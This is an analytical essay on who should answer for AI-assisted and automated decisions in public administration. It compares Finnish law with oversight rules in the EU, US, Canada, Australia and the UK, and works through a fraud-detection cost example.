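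Supervision is weaker than the list of duties might suggest. The Information Management Board, attached to the Ministry of Finance, evaluates how authorities follow the information management rules and issues recommendations, but it cannot annul a decision, fine an agency or punish an official. The Ombudsman can bring charges against officials, but the report for the Nordic Council of Ministers found that courts play little part in overseeing digital administration across the region. It is therefore hard to predict how a Finnish criminal court would judge someone who tested a system carelessly.

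The new law holds the people behind the system accountable for their own official acts, such as writing, testing or approving a rule properly. The first bill also relied on these people, but it would have made an expert who wrote a rule accountable for a decision about a stranger's residence permit, without making clear how. The Constitutional Law Committee rejected that indirect accountability. The new approach is fairer, and a breach is easier to prove. But nobody is personally accountable for the individual decision as such, and if everyone has done their job with reasonable care, nobody may be at fault for a wrong decision.

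### Officials who use AI as support

Finnish law still allows machine-learned systems in a supporting role. A language model may summarise a housing file, or a risk model may suggest which claims to check, as long as an official makes the decision. Mäntylä and colleagues described this as the law in November 2025, more than two years after the reform.

The caseworker who uses the summary is fully accountable under Section 118, since the decision is her official act. If a human rapporteur had prepared the case and left out the landlord's letter, the rapporteur would have shared the responsibility. A language model that does much of a rapporteur's work can't share the responsibility, so the caseworker bears more of it.

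Finland's 2023 rules also give her little help because they cover only full automation. The duties to document, test and formally approve a system do not apply to a tool that only supports her. These rules contain the most detailed set of personal duties, but they cover the systems that are easiest to understand. They require an agency to record who is responsible for a program that multiplies wages by a percentage, but not for a supporting language model whose omissions nobody can predict. Data protection law and the general duty to investigate a case properly still apply, and the EU AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems.

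Excluding machine learning was still reasonable. Such a system has no readable rules to document, and a claimant should not lose a benefit because his case resembles other people's. However, a ban on full automation protects claimants only if the official makes the decision herself. If she has no time to read the files, she answers for the output of a system that the law would not allow to decide alone.

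### The argument for personal responsibility

When a machine contributes to a decision, named officials must answer for that decision, because people must answer for the use of public power and a machine cannot. This argument for personal responsibility does not depend on Finnish law.

There are good reasons to make officials answer personally for how they use public power. Agencies act only through the people who work for them. If a court orders an agency to pay damages, the money comes from taxpayers, including the claimant, and the manager who caused the problem may not notice. An official who must answer personally has more reason to be careful. She can also better resist pressure from above, because she can tell her manager that she would be breaking the law by complying.

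But many democracies don't use Finland's strict version. They hold the agency liable in court and the minister answerable in parliament, and discipline officials internally. Their claimants are not obviously treated worse, and Finland rarely prosecutes. The premise is more plausible if it requires only that, for every use of public power, there are people who can be made to explain it and who face consequences if they neglected their duties. This weaker form does not require an official to be criminally liable for each decision.

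Present AI systems cannot answer personally for a decision. A language model can produce an explanation, however unreliable, but it faces no consequences. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) argues that accountability needs someone who responds to penalties. People respond to them because they dislike losing money, rank or years of their lives. A legislature could declare an AI system a legal person and attach an insurance fund to it. The fund could compensate the man for his lost benefit, but the system would lose nothing, and no one would have more reason to take care next time.

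If someone must answer for how power is used and a machine can't, then some person must, but it does not follow that any official the law names is suitable. The Immigration Service bill named the director general, who could not have known about or prevented most errors. Personal responsibility is fair only if the official had a duty, knew or should have known what was going wrong, and could have done something about it. Most objections to personal accountability are doubts about whether anyone meets these conditions when AI is involved.

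### Many hands

In 2015 the software of Finland's Social Insurance Institution miscalculated how long a student had studied because it did not account for his absence for military service. It sent the result to the Tax Administration, whose software then denied him a deduction. He noticed only years later, and the institution had trouble finding the cause. In 2019 an official manually issued a corrected decision that did not mention the original error.

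Several people contributed to this mistake. Someone translated the rules on study time into code, someone tested the code, and someone arranged for the tax software to use the result without checking it. Each may have thought that another office would catch such errors. This is the problem of many hands. Software makes it worse because the people involved may work for different organisations and may have left years before anyone notices the mistake.

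Bovens describes four ways to deal with the problem, and the 2023 legislation comes closest to the one that judges each official on her own contribution. The duty to document tasks supplies the evidence this requires. If the records show that nobody tested the program with a student who had done military service, a court can ask whether the person in charge of testing should have thought of it.

Personal accountability works less well when the error lies between two people's tasks. A designer at one agency may have followed her instructions, and a designer at another may have had good reason to trust official data. The records would then show that both were careful, even though the decision was wrong. Agencies can reduce the problem by making someone responsible for the connection between the two systems, but they can't foresee every combination.

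### Responsibility gaps

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine that learns from data causes harm, there may be nobody whom it would be fair to blame. He called this a responsibility gap. People normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could foresee and control its behaviour, but a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could predict.

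The problem of many hands and the responsibility gap need different remedies. In the student's case, where many hands were involved, better records might show that someone was careless. In a responsibility gap, if Matthias is right, even perfect records would show only that nobody could have predicted what the machine would do.

*Lainkäytön automaatio* (Nurro 2021), a Finnish study of automated judgments in undisputed debt cases, distinguishes a compensation gap, where the injured person gets no money, from a retribution gap, where there is nobody to punish. The compensation gap is easier to close, because the state can pay without identifying a guilty official. Finnish law already recognises "anonymous negligence", where an organisation is liable although nobody knows which of its staff made the mistake. Nurro also discusses how the threshold for bringing a claim and the need to show fault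 can still prevent compensation. Someone who has lost a few hundred euros of housing benefit will rarely find a lawsuit worthwhile. The state could instead pay fixed compensation for wrong automated decisions without requiring proof of fault.

Schmitz and Bryson argue that people create gaps in responsibility through decisions about the technology and the organisation, and that AI does not make these gaps inevitable. They call arrangements in which responsibility disappears "ethics sinks". An agency can keep records, give staff the means to check that a system works, and maintain clear lines of human responsibility. If it does none of this, the gap results from negligence.

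This is a good answer to much of what Matthias describes. Nobody could predict that the model would omit this particular letter, but the agency's managers could know that language models sometimes omit important facts, and could estimate how often. They can answer for whether they tested for such omissions and what they did about them.

Some of the gap remains. Suppose the agency tested the model properly, found that it missed important facts less often than experienced staff did, and gave caseworkers enough time to check the files. The man could still lose his benefit because of an error that nobody was careless in missing. He should get his money back, and someone should explain what happened. But there is no reason to close the retribution gap, since that would mean punishing someone who did nothing wrong.

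### Blame for the person nearest the failure

Institutions under pressure often find someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in complex automated systems, the human operator may take the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it, even if she had little control over what happened. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots, who were used to flying with automation, lost control of the plane.

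The caseworker is in a similar position. Her name is on the decision, the landlord's letter was in the file, and anyone can see afterwards that she should have read page 31. It takes much more work to find out who wrote the instruction for the summaries or why she had 120 files that day. Schmitz and Bryson describe a traditional bargain in public service, in which officials give up some freedom to act on their convictions and in return carry little blame if they follow the rules. If her agency makes her use a tool and then lets her take the blame for its errors, it breaks that bargain even though she kept her side.

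Finnish law offers the official some protection. Under the Criminal Code, she is negligent only if she failed to take care that she was able to take. If she could not have read the files in the time she had, she has a good defence. Her defence would be weaker if she had time but went home early instead, or if she knew the summaries were unreliable and told nobody.

Section 118 also covers the official acts of managers. A manager who sets a caseload that makes proper review impossible has made her own decision, and a court could examine whether it was lawful. The section does not limit investigations to the person who signed, but investigators may stop there anyway, because a signature is easy to find and agencies seldom keep equally clear records of who chose the tool, the caseload and the instructions. Extending the duty to document tasks so that it covers decision support would therefore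 help protect caseworkers.

### Fear of punishment and error reports

Hirvonen asks whether accountability for automated decisions should be personal or rest with the organisation. Research on accidents gives a reason to be careful with personal punishment. Sidney Dekker, a researcher on human error and safety, argues that prosecuting people for mistakes makes complex systems more dangerous. Accidents usually have several causes, each of which would have been harmless alone. A trial concentrates on one person's share, so the other causes remain after her conviction, and her colleagues learn to keep quiet about their own mistakes.

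Front-line staff on Britain's railways told researchers that a culture of blame made people reluctant to report incidents to their superiors, and they overwhelmingly wanted to keep a confidential reporting system. Writers on medicine have likewise argued that doctors won't discuss errors openly while doing so is likely to lead to a lawsuit. These are mostly accounts by people who work in these fields, so they are better evidence that fear discourages reporting than of how many accidents it causes.

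The argument applies especially to software because software repeats its errors. Suppose the caseworker has approved dozens of decisions without opening the files, and then discovers that the summaries regularly leave out letters from third parties. If she tells her manager, the agency can change the instruction to the model and reopen every affected case, including her colleagues' cases. But her report would also be evidence that she neglected her duty. If she says nothing, the same omission may harm hundreds more claimants. An agency loses much less when an ordinary human mistake goes unreported.

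Safety researchers favour a "just culture", in which people have clear duties and can report honest mistakes safely, but still answer for serious misconduct. The EU's 2014 regulation on reporting civil aviation incidents adopts this idea. It protects staff from being disadvantaged for what they report, unless they committed wilful misconduct or showed a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk.

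The Finnish rules fit this model in part. They define duties clearly, which also protects officials from blame for other people's work, and the Criminal Code excludes petty breaches. But the threshold for punishment is lower than aviation's threshold for losing protection, because ordinary negligence may be an offence if its effects are more than petty. The caseworker cannot know in advance how a court would judge dozens of unread files. Finland could reduce this uncertainty by barring the use of an official's own timely report as evidence against her unless she acted with serious disregard for the people affected.

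The comparison with aviation has limits. Pilots who make a serious mistake may die with their passengers, so they have a strong reason to be careful even without the threat of prison. Caseworkers do not share a claimant's risk of becoming homeless. Airline passengers also choose to fly, while claimants cannot take their cases to another benefit office. For both reasons, it would be wrong to remove personal accountability from public officials altogether.

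### Dividing the responsibility

Personal and organisational liability serve different purposes. An agency can pay compensation, reopen cases and replace a faulty system, none of which a convicted caseworker could do. It can also be liable when no single person was at fault. But an agency may treat compensation as a normal operating cost, particularly if it saves more by automating than it pays to the few claimants who sue. Its managers have more reason to prevent errors if they personally face some of the consequences.

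The best arrangement would make the agency liable for any unlawful decision, even if the claimant cannot identify a careless official. Individuals would answer for their own defined tasks, usually through explanation, retraining or discipline, and courts would punish only intentional wrongdoing and serious disregard of duty. This would be stricter on agencies than a rule that depends on fault, and more lenient on staff than Finland's present law. It would keep the main advantage of the 2023 legislation, which is that people know beforehand what they must answer for.

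In the housing case, the agency would restore the man's benefit and compensate him for the loss. The official who approved the summarising tool would have to show what tests she had seen and what they revealed about missing documents. If she had approved it without tests, she would be more to blame than the caseworker, because her decision affected every claimant. The manager would have to explain why four minutes per file seemed enough, and the person who wrote the instruction for the summaries would have to explain why it did not cover letters from third parties.

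The caseworker would have to say whether she opened the file, and if not, why. If she had no time and had told her manager so, she did what the agency could reasonably ask of her. If she had fifteen minutes and relied on the summary out of habit, she was careless, and a warning might be appropriate. If she read the letter, understood that it might justify a waiver and approved the reduction anyway to meet her target, the man would have good reason to want her punished. The error in the summary would not excuse her then, because she knew what it had left out.

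## How oversight duties are assigned

An agency can fairly blame its staff for neglecting a task only if it had assigned them that task. In the housing case, there is little point in asking why nobody checked the summaries for missing letters if that was nobody's job.

Whenever officials use AI outputs, six duties must be assigned. Someone must approve the system for a particular purpose, based on tests. Someone must operate it, for example by writing the instruction for the summaries and training the staff. Someone must review outputs in individual cases, as the caseworker does when she opens the file. Someone must monitor results across many cases, because a caseworker can't tell from her own files that the summaries regularly omit letters from third parties. Someone must be able to stop the system and know when to do so. And someone must answer to outsiders, such as a claimant, a court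 or a parliament, for what the system did and why the agency used it.

One person can hold several of these duties, but each duty should be assigned to a specific post. If a rule only requires "the agency" to monitor a system, every official can assume that a colleague is doing it. The table compares five sets of rules by this standard. An entry of "Agency" means that the rules give the duty to the organisation and let it choose the person. The Canadian entries follow the 2023 text, which the government amended in June 2025.

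| Duty | EU | United States | Canada | Australia | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Agency | Official who signs for the risk | Assistant deputy minister; for riskier systems, also the department's head or ministers | Use case owner assesses; board or senior executive oversees high-risk uses | Agency |
| Operate | Agency | Agency | Assistant deputy minister | Agency | Agency |
| Review outputs | Overseers whom the agency appoints | Agency | A person makes the final decision at the two highest risk levels | No named holder | Agency |
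| Monitor | Agency | Chief AI officer sets up the process | Assistant deputy minister | Use case owner | Agency |
| Stop | Agency and its overseers | Agency | No named holder | No named holder | No named holder |
| Answer to outsiders | Agency | Agency | Assistant deputy minister | Agency; accountable official answers to a central agency | Agency; its top official answers to Parliament |

### The EU AI Act

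The AI Act places most of these duties on the deployer, the Act's term for the body that uses a system under its own authority. If a housing office buys a scoring tool, the office is the deployer and the company that built the tool is the provider.

Article 26 requires the office to use a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions and appoint competent overseers. The office must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the supervisory authority.

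Article 27 also requires public bodies to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The body must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm could result and how people will oversee the system. It must also plan what to do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the supervisory authority. The authority does not have to approve them, so the body can use the system even if it has done little to reduce the risks it described.

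The office has to monitor the system based on the provider's instructions. If those instructions don't mention letters from third parties, an office that does only what they require won't look for missing ones. The summarising tool might also fall outside the high-risk class, because the Act exempts some systems that only perform a preparatory task and don't profile people. A provider could argue that summarising is preparatory, even though the summary may be all the caseworker reads.

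These duties do not apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744, the amending law of July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The delay covers deployers as well as providers, so nobody can yet measure how well public bodies comply. Penalties for public bodies that don't comply will vary, because each member state decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined.

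### US federal agencies

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget known as M-25-21, sets the main rules for US federal agencies. Each agency must have a chief AI officer and follow seven minimum practices for every high-impact use of AI: testing before launch, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, training for operators, suitable human oversight, human review and appeal for the people affected, and a way for users and the public to give feedback.

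The memo is unusually clear that an official must sign the impact assessment to accept the risk, after a colleague who did not help develop the system has reviewed it. But it also says that officials at "the lowest appropriate level" should accept risks, preferably those who answer for the programme's results. In a housing office, that could be the manager who needs the tool to clear a backlog.

Agencies need not apply the minimum practices if the AI output is not a principal basis for a decision, or if the use is a small, short pilot that the chief AI officer has certified. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice in writing if it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days.

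Software that only follows rules written by people does not count as AI under the memo, so none of these duties would apply to the program that defines a household as two adults registered at the same address. Finland's rules have the opposite gap, since they cover fully automated, rule-based decisions but not AI that supports an official.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices or stop using the system. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, journalists asked 28 agencies about their progress. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields in its public inventory for each of its 90 operational high-impact uses. It had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. This is the best record among the large users, though a completed field does not show how good the testing was.

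Other agencies' statements were less reliable. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished and that staff were still developing the monitoring. The State Department's inventory had no information on appeals for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation neither answered nor published updated inventories. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by their biometric data, and the public cannot tell whether the department has tested it thoroughly.

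The Department of Energy moved two Microsoft Copilot tools out of the high-impact class, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These decisions may well be right, since a general office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone. But each decision reduced the agency's own workload, and the memo doesn't require anyone outside the agency to check it.

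### Canada

Canada comes closest to giving one person most of the duties. The *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that make or support decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests, whether or not they use machine learning. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another official whom the department head names, is responsible for having the system assessed, tested and monitored, publishing the assessment, and telling people how to challenge a decision.

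The assessment is a questionnaire that assigns each system one of four impact levels. Under the 2023 text, a person must make the final decision at the two highest levels. The head of the department must approve a system at the third level. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve one at the fourth level, where a system could do serious and lasting harm.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed making the assistant deputy minister's responsibility more explicit. The assistant deputy minister would personally approve the assessment and sign a report confirming compliance before the system went live. Departments would also record complaints, unexpected effects and overrides by officials, and use these records to correct the system. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*,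 the amendments of June 2025 strengthened senior accountability, testing and monitoring.

The directive has large exceptions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes systems from before April 2020 unless a department has significantly modified them. It also lists the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, among the excluded institutions. The federal AI register includes an agency system that searches billions of records for fraudulent transactions, so the public can learn that the system exists, but the directive does not require anyone at the agency to assess it.

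It is hard to tell how well departments comply. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted only 18 published assessments in 2024, five years after the directive began. The register now lists 409 systems, but Das and colleagues classify 86% of them as internal tools, so the difference doesn't mean that hundreds of assessments are missing. Only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations appear in the register. The government compiled this first version from existing documents, such as assessments and answers to parliamentary questions, so an absent organisation may have no AI or may never have had to write about it.

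The register's main fields cover each system's developer, vendor, users and data, but not the official responsible for the system. Das and colleagues describe one system that highlights "essential details" for officers who review employers' applications to hire foreign workers. Applicants can't find out from the register who checks whether the system highlights the right details.

### Australia

Australia began with one senior official per agency and later added an owner for each AI system. Under the 2024 version of its policy, most federal agencies had to appoint an accountable official and publish a statement on how they use AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountable officials* made this official accountable for carrying out the policy, but not responsible for the agency's AI systems. The official could therefore fulfil this duty even if nobody was accountable for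 a risk score produced by one of those systems.

Version 2.0 of the policy, in force since 15 December 2025, fills part of this gap. The Digital Transformation Agency's current *Standard for accountability* requires an "accountable use case owner" for each AI use within the policy's scope. The owner must assess the use, monitor it regularly and reassess it when necessary. Each agency must record the owner's name and email address in an internal register and share the register every six months with the Digital Transformation Agency, which coordinates AI policy across government. ACS (2025), a professional body for technology workers, calls these changes a more rigorous framework. High-risk uses also need oversight by a board or senior executive.

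The standard lets agencies split each role among several people, and it gives neither role an express duty to stop a failing system. An accountable official must notify the Digital Transformation Agency of a new high-risk use, but the standard says the notice is not meant to prevent the official's own agency from going ahead.

The best evidence on compliance concerns the earlier version. For *AI Transparency in Practice* (2026), Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair searched for the published statements in August 2025, six months after the deadline. They found 110, some from bodies that had published voluntarily. The Digital Transformation Agency regarded 92 agencies as bound by the policy and compliant, but the researchers found no statement for another 30 bodies that the policy might cover. In *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* (2026), Johnson notes that the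 Digital Transformation Agency considered some of these 30 not to be covered.

Many of the statements were uninformative. Eleven did not mention an accountable official, including eight from agencies that used AI. Fourteen did not address human oversight, and half of those came from agencies that used AI. Nineteen repeated or paraphrased the official standard without explaining what the agency did. In five cases, the researchers could not determine whether the agency used AI.

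An agency that ignores the policy faces no set penalty, and Weatherall and colleagues doubt that a court would enforce the policy, because Australian judges rarely give a remedy for breach of a mere policy. A separate privacy law goes further by requiring many agencies, from 10 December 2026, to describe their automated decisions in their privacy policies. The Digital Transformation Agency also now publishes a central list of the statements, as the researchers recommended.

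### The United Kingdom

The UK has no AI-specific law that assigns these duties. It relies on general administrative and data protection law, and on guidance such as the government's 2025 *AI Playbook*, which tells departments to keep meaningful human control and to know who is responsible. Each department decides who approves, monitors or stops a system. Its most senior civil servant, the accounting officer, answers to Parliament for how the department spends public money. Parliament can question this officer about a wasteful AI project, but the officer is too far removed from individual cases to explain why one person's housing award was reduced.

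Departments publish some of these arrangements in records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. A record names the team and senior official responsible, and describes the supplier, the human review and the ways to appeal. Since 2024, government policy has required these records for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or deal with the public directly.

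Departments were slow to comply. In March 2025, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 records had been published by January. The committee could not say what share of the tools in use these records covered, because no complete list of the tools existed. A UK record can be more useful to a claimant than a Canadian register entry because it names someone to ask, but only if the department has published one.

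### Promoting AI and policing it

In the United States, chief AI officers must both promote AI adoption and oversee compliance with the safeguards. They also certify pilots and can waive the minimum practices. An April 2025 fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy".

An officer who oversees a system she championed may find it hard to judge fairly, even if she is honest. Suppose she persuaded a housing office to buy a tool that summarises claimants' files, and told ministers it would halve the backlog. A year later, a colleague shows her that it omits important letters in 3% of files. Stopping the tool would bring the backlog back at once and make her project's failure visible, while keeping it would harm claimants, most of whom don't know about the omissions. She therefore has a reason to delay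 the decision by asking for another study.

Australia's Department of Finance (2025) introduced chief AI officers to speed up adoption, alongside the existing accountable officials, who manage risk. The department wanted different people in the two roles where possible. But when iTnews asked 30 agencies about their plans in late 2025, it found that they were likely to add the chief AI officer job to an existing senior role, and that some officials could end up with both roles. By 22 May 2026, agencies had notified the department of 42 chief AI officer appointments.

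IP Australia, which grants patents and trade marks, deliberately combined responsibility for driving AI adoption with accountability for its risks. Information Age's *Govt agencies that missed the chief AI officer deadline* quotes a June 2026 audit in which the agency said it wanted to avoid "a dichotomy" between the two. The concern is reasonable, because an official who only polices AI may learn about a project too late to change it and has little to lose by refusing everything. If the official who promotes AI must also answer for its failures, she has a reason to choose good projects.

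The argument is strongest while a project is being designed, when safety and success mostly require the same things. It is much weaker once the agency has spent the money and made promises. The Department of Finance told people with both roles to manage the tension of being "both advocate and guardian", but telling people to manage a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Finnish law would not let a caseworker decide her sister's claim, even if she promised to manage the conflict.

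A small agency may have only one person with the necessary knowledge, but it can still have someone else make the decisions where the conflict is greatest: whether a system counts as high-risk, whether to waive a safeguard and whether to stop the system. The US memo's main protection is the independent review before an official accepts the risk. However, the reviewer works for the same agency, and the official must receive the reviewer's comments but need not follow them. The chief AI officer can also waive the review. FedScoop found one such waiver, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy had not classified that tool as high-impact, so the waiver may have mattered little, but the officer can also waive reviews of systems that affect people's rights.

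### When the vendor holds the evidence

Suppose the agency bought its system from a company, and the man with the housing claim asks why the system gave him a risk score of 17. The agency has to justify its decision, but the company holds the model, the training data and the test results, and says they are trade secrets. SCHUFA's customers were in this position when the credit agency would not explain its scores. In Canada's register, outside vendors developed 38% of the 409 systems, and Microsoft alone accounts for 46.

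If an agency can't get the vendor's code, model or data, the US memo requires it to test the system in other ways, such as by sending it queries and studying the answers. The housing office could put 200 old files through the summarising tool and count the important letters it leaves out. The memo also lets the agency give its test data to the vendor and receive the results, but this is riskier because the vendor can then adjust the product to pass the test. The memo recommends checking that vendors don't train their systems on the test data, and an agency can make such training harder by keeping some of the files to itself.

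Such tests show how often a system fails, but not why it gave one man a 17. They may also be of little use in his case if the vendor has since updated the model, because the version that processed his claim may no longer exist. The agency therefore needs rights to evidence about individual cases and past versions, which it can usually get only by contract. Under the AI Act, the provider must supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy and limits. The supervisory authority can demand the technical documentation and, as a last resort, the source code, but a deployer has no general right to either.

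Governments have proposed contract terms of differing strength. The US memo recommends that agencies keep rights to their own data and any improvements in it, avoid dependence on one vendor, and stop vendors from using the data to train commercial products without permission. It also encourages agencies to document where the training data came from and to consider terms on monitoring and evaluation. These terms protect the agency as a customer and would help it change supplier, but they would do much less to help it explain a score to a claimant.

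Canada's directive is stricter. Its 2023 text required departments to obtain and keep all released versions of proprietary software components. The government also had to retain the right to access and test the system for an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outside experts examine it. In 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed applying the duty to keep versions to all software, including the government's own. These terms suit a scoring model that a department can store on its own computers, but a vendor that runs a large language model on its own servers is unlikely to hand over a copy.

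The EU's model contractual clauses for public buyers of AI, updated in 2025, include a version for high-risk systems that requires the supplier to help the public body explain how the system reached a particular result. The clauses are voluntary, but a housing office that had used them could ask the vendor which factors led to the score of 17.

For a language model, the most useful contract term may be a duty to keep records. The agency should be able to store the file it sent, the instruction, the summary and the exact version of the model for as long as a claimant can challenge the decision. The vendor should announce updates early enough for the agency to repeat its tests, and keep the old version available for a fixed period. A court could then see, for example, that a landlord's letter was in the file but not in the summary, without learning trade secrets.

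A vendor may have good reasons for secrecy, such as preventing evasion, but it can usually still show the evidence in confidence to an auditor or judge. A large vendor may refuse to agree to this, particularly for a standard product sold unchanged to millions of customers. And if even a model's maker can't understand its reasoning, the vendor can't explain it, whatever the contract requires. An agency that can't get the evidence it needs to give reasons shouldn't use the product for decisions that require them, though it could still use it for other work, such as sorting the post.

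### Central oversight or agency by agency

Most of these rules let the agency that wants a system judge how risky it is, which is the strongest reason for central oversight. A housing office under pressure to cut its backlog will be tempted to decide that a summary is not the principal basis for a decision. A central office doesn't face that pressure, and it can apply the same test to every department, so that a tool doesn't count as high-impact in one and harmless in another.

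A central office can also notice problems that no agency would see alone. If twelve agencies use the same language model and one discovers that it leaves out letters from third parties, the office can collect that report and warn the other eleven. It can hire experts to test the model, which few small agencies could afford to do. A government that buys for all its agencies can demand better terms from a vendor than a single housing office can.

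A central office, however, knows little about housing benefit. Its experts could measure how many documents a summary omits, but they might not know that a letter about a fire can justify a waiver. They would also be slower to act, so when caseworkers find a serious fault, their own manager should be able to turn the tool off without waiting for a central committee.

Central approval can also weaken the agency's sense of responsibility, because its managers can answer any complaint by saying that the experts approved the system. Finland's Constitutional Law Committee rejected a bill that would have made a distant director general answer for every automated decision, and a central committee would be even more distant from those decisions.

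A central office is not necessarily neutral, because it may also be responsible for promoting AI. The Office of Management and Budget directs US agencies to remove barriers to AI and also collects their compliance reports. In Australia, the Department of Finance has a unit to help speed up adoption. A briefing the department released under freedom of information law lists A$166.4 million over three years to expand a government AI platform and build an assistant for staff. The Digital Transformation Agency received A$7.7 million over four years for governance, including a committee to advise on high-risk uses. The gap shows that most of the staff and attention will go to building software, but it doesn't prove that governance is neglected, because building software costs more than advising on it. Johnson reports that the government also spent almost A$200,000 on finding experts for a separate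 national advisory body, then scrapped the body.

Oversight duties can be divided between agencies and a central office. Agencies should keep the duties that depend on knowing the cases: operating the system, reviewing its outputs and monitoring it day to day. Their managers should be able to stop a system immediately and should answer to claimants for the result. The central office should have no responsibility for adoption. It should decide disputed risk classifications and waiver requests, publish the registers, pass on fault reports, and have its own power to suspend a system.

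A small staff could check every decision by a US agency to remove a use of AI from the higher-risk class or to grant a waiver. Agencies have thousands of uses of AI, far too many for one office to examine closely, but they removed only 32 from that class between 2024 and 2025, and waivers are still rare. The staff would also have to sample the uses that agencies never classified as high-risk, since a tool that summarises housing files could easily be among them.

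## What it means for an AI system to work efficiently in government

Efficiency means getting more results for each hour or euro spent, as when an official promises that a tool will halve a backlog. This is a legitimate aim, because an agency can't give claimants the money it wastes on slow work. But Rystrøm and colleagues' typology of AI systems includes five public values, and efficiency is part of only one. The others concern transparency, explanation, non-discrimination and accountability, so anyone who has to approve or stop a system needs to consider these as well as its speed.

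### Efficient, accurate, effective and lawful

Efficiency is the amount an agency achieves for a given cost or time. Accuracy is how often the system's outputs are right. A system is effective if using it achieves the programme's purpose, such as keeping people housed. Its use is lawful if the agency has the legal power to use it, bases the resulting decisions on relevant grounds and follows a proper procedure.

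Suppose a housing office replaces its caseworkers with a program that cuts the award of anyone who has another adult registered at the address. The program is efficient, because it decides 100,000 claims overnight for a few cents each. But it is inaccurate, because many of those adults moved out long ago. It is also ineffective, because tenants who lose money fall behind on their rent and some lose their homes. And it is unlawful, because the law requires the office to consider waiving the reduction and nobody does.

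The program is efficient only if the office counts every decision as a result. If it counted only correct and lawful awards, the cost per result would be much higher. Many agencies don't know their costs well enough to calculate either figure. *Government services*, a report by the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, found that departments are neither required nor sufficiently encouraged to work out detailed costs for individual services. A department that doesn't know what a benefit decision costs can't show that AI has made it cheaper.

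An accurate prediction may not help anyone. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a Wisconsin system that predicts which pupils will drop out of school, and a study that found it had little or no effect on their success. In a separate trial, researchers randomly gave some caseworkers a tool that recommended employment programmes for job seekers, but the caseworkers largely ignored it. By contrast, Georgia State University used data to guide its student advisers, and this raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial.

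### A fraud detector in numbers

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims and 2% of them are fraudulent. Its system flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. Officials spend ten minutes on each flagged claim. They clear 60% of the flagged honest claims and mistakenly clear 10% of the flagged fraudulent ones.

| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims | Share of flags that are right |
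|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 2,000 | 98,000 | |
| Flagged by the system | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |
| Still flagged after review | 1,440 | 1,960 | 42% |

Three quarters of the flags are wrong, even though the system wrongly flags only 5% of honest claims, because there are 49 honest claims for every fraudulent one. The supplier could truthfully advertise an accuracy of almost 95%, since the system classifies 94,700 of the 100,000 claims correctly. But overall accuracy is a poor measure of a fraud detector when fraud is rare. A system that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate here and catch no fraud.

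The system is nevertheless good at choosing which claims to check. If officials picked 6,500 claims at random, they would expect about 130 to be fraudulent, compared with 1,600 of the 6,500 that the system selects. The review takes about 1,083 hours, or six to seven months of work for one person. Together, the system and the reviewers catch 72% of the fraud, but 58% of the people they still suspect after the review are honest.

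### What the wrong accusations cost

Suppose the agency now stops payment on every claim that is still flagged. Each claim is worth €1,000, the software costs €200,000 a year and a reviewer costs €40 an hour. The agency could report that it had stopped €3.4 million in payments at a cost of about €243,000, a return of €14 for every euro spent.

However, €1.96 million of that money belongs to honest claimants, and the actual fraud comes to €1.44 million. An agency that counts all the money it withholds as savings will appear to save more as its system makes more mistakes.

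Suppose also that half of the wrongly accused people appeal, that they all win, and that each appeal costs the agency €500. The appeals cost €490,000, and the agency must still pay these claimants their €980,000. It keeps another €980,000 from the people who did not appeal, but this does not save society money because those people lose the same amount. After the costs of software, review and appeals, about €707,000 of the €1.44 million is left.

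That is about €361 for each of the 1,960 wrongly accused people. If a false accusation does more than €361 of harm on average, not counting the withheld benefit, the system does more harm than good. Interest on a loan to cover the rent, several days spent on an appeal and months of worry could easily exceed that amount.

A favourable balance would still not make the stopped payments lawful. The law entitles each claimant to a decision on relevant grounds, and recovering money from other people does not release an agency from that duty.

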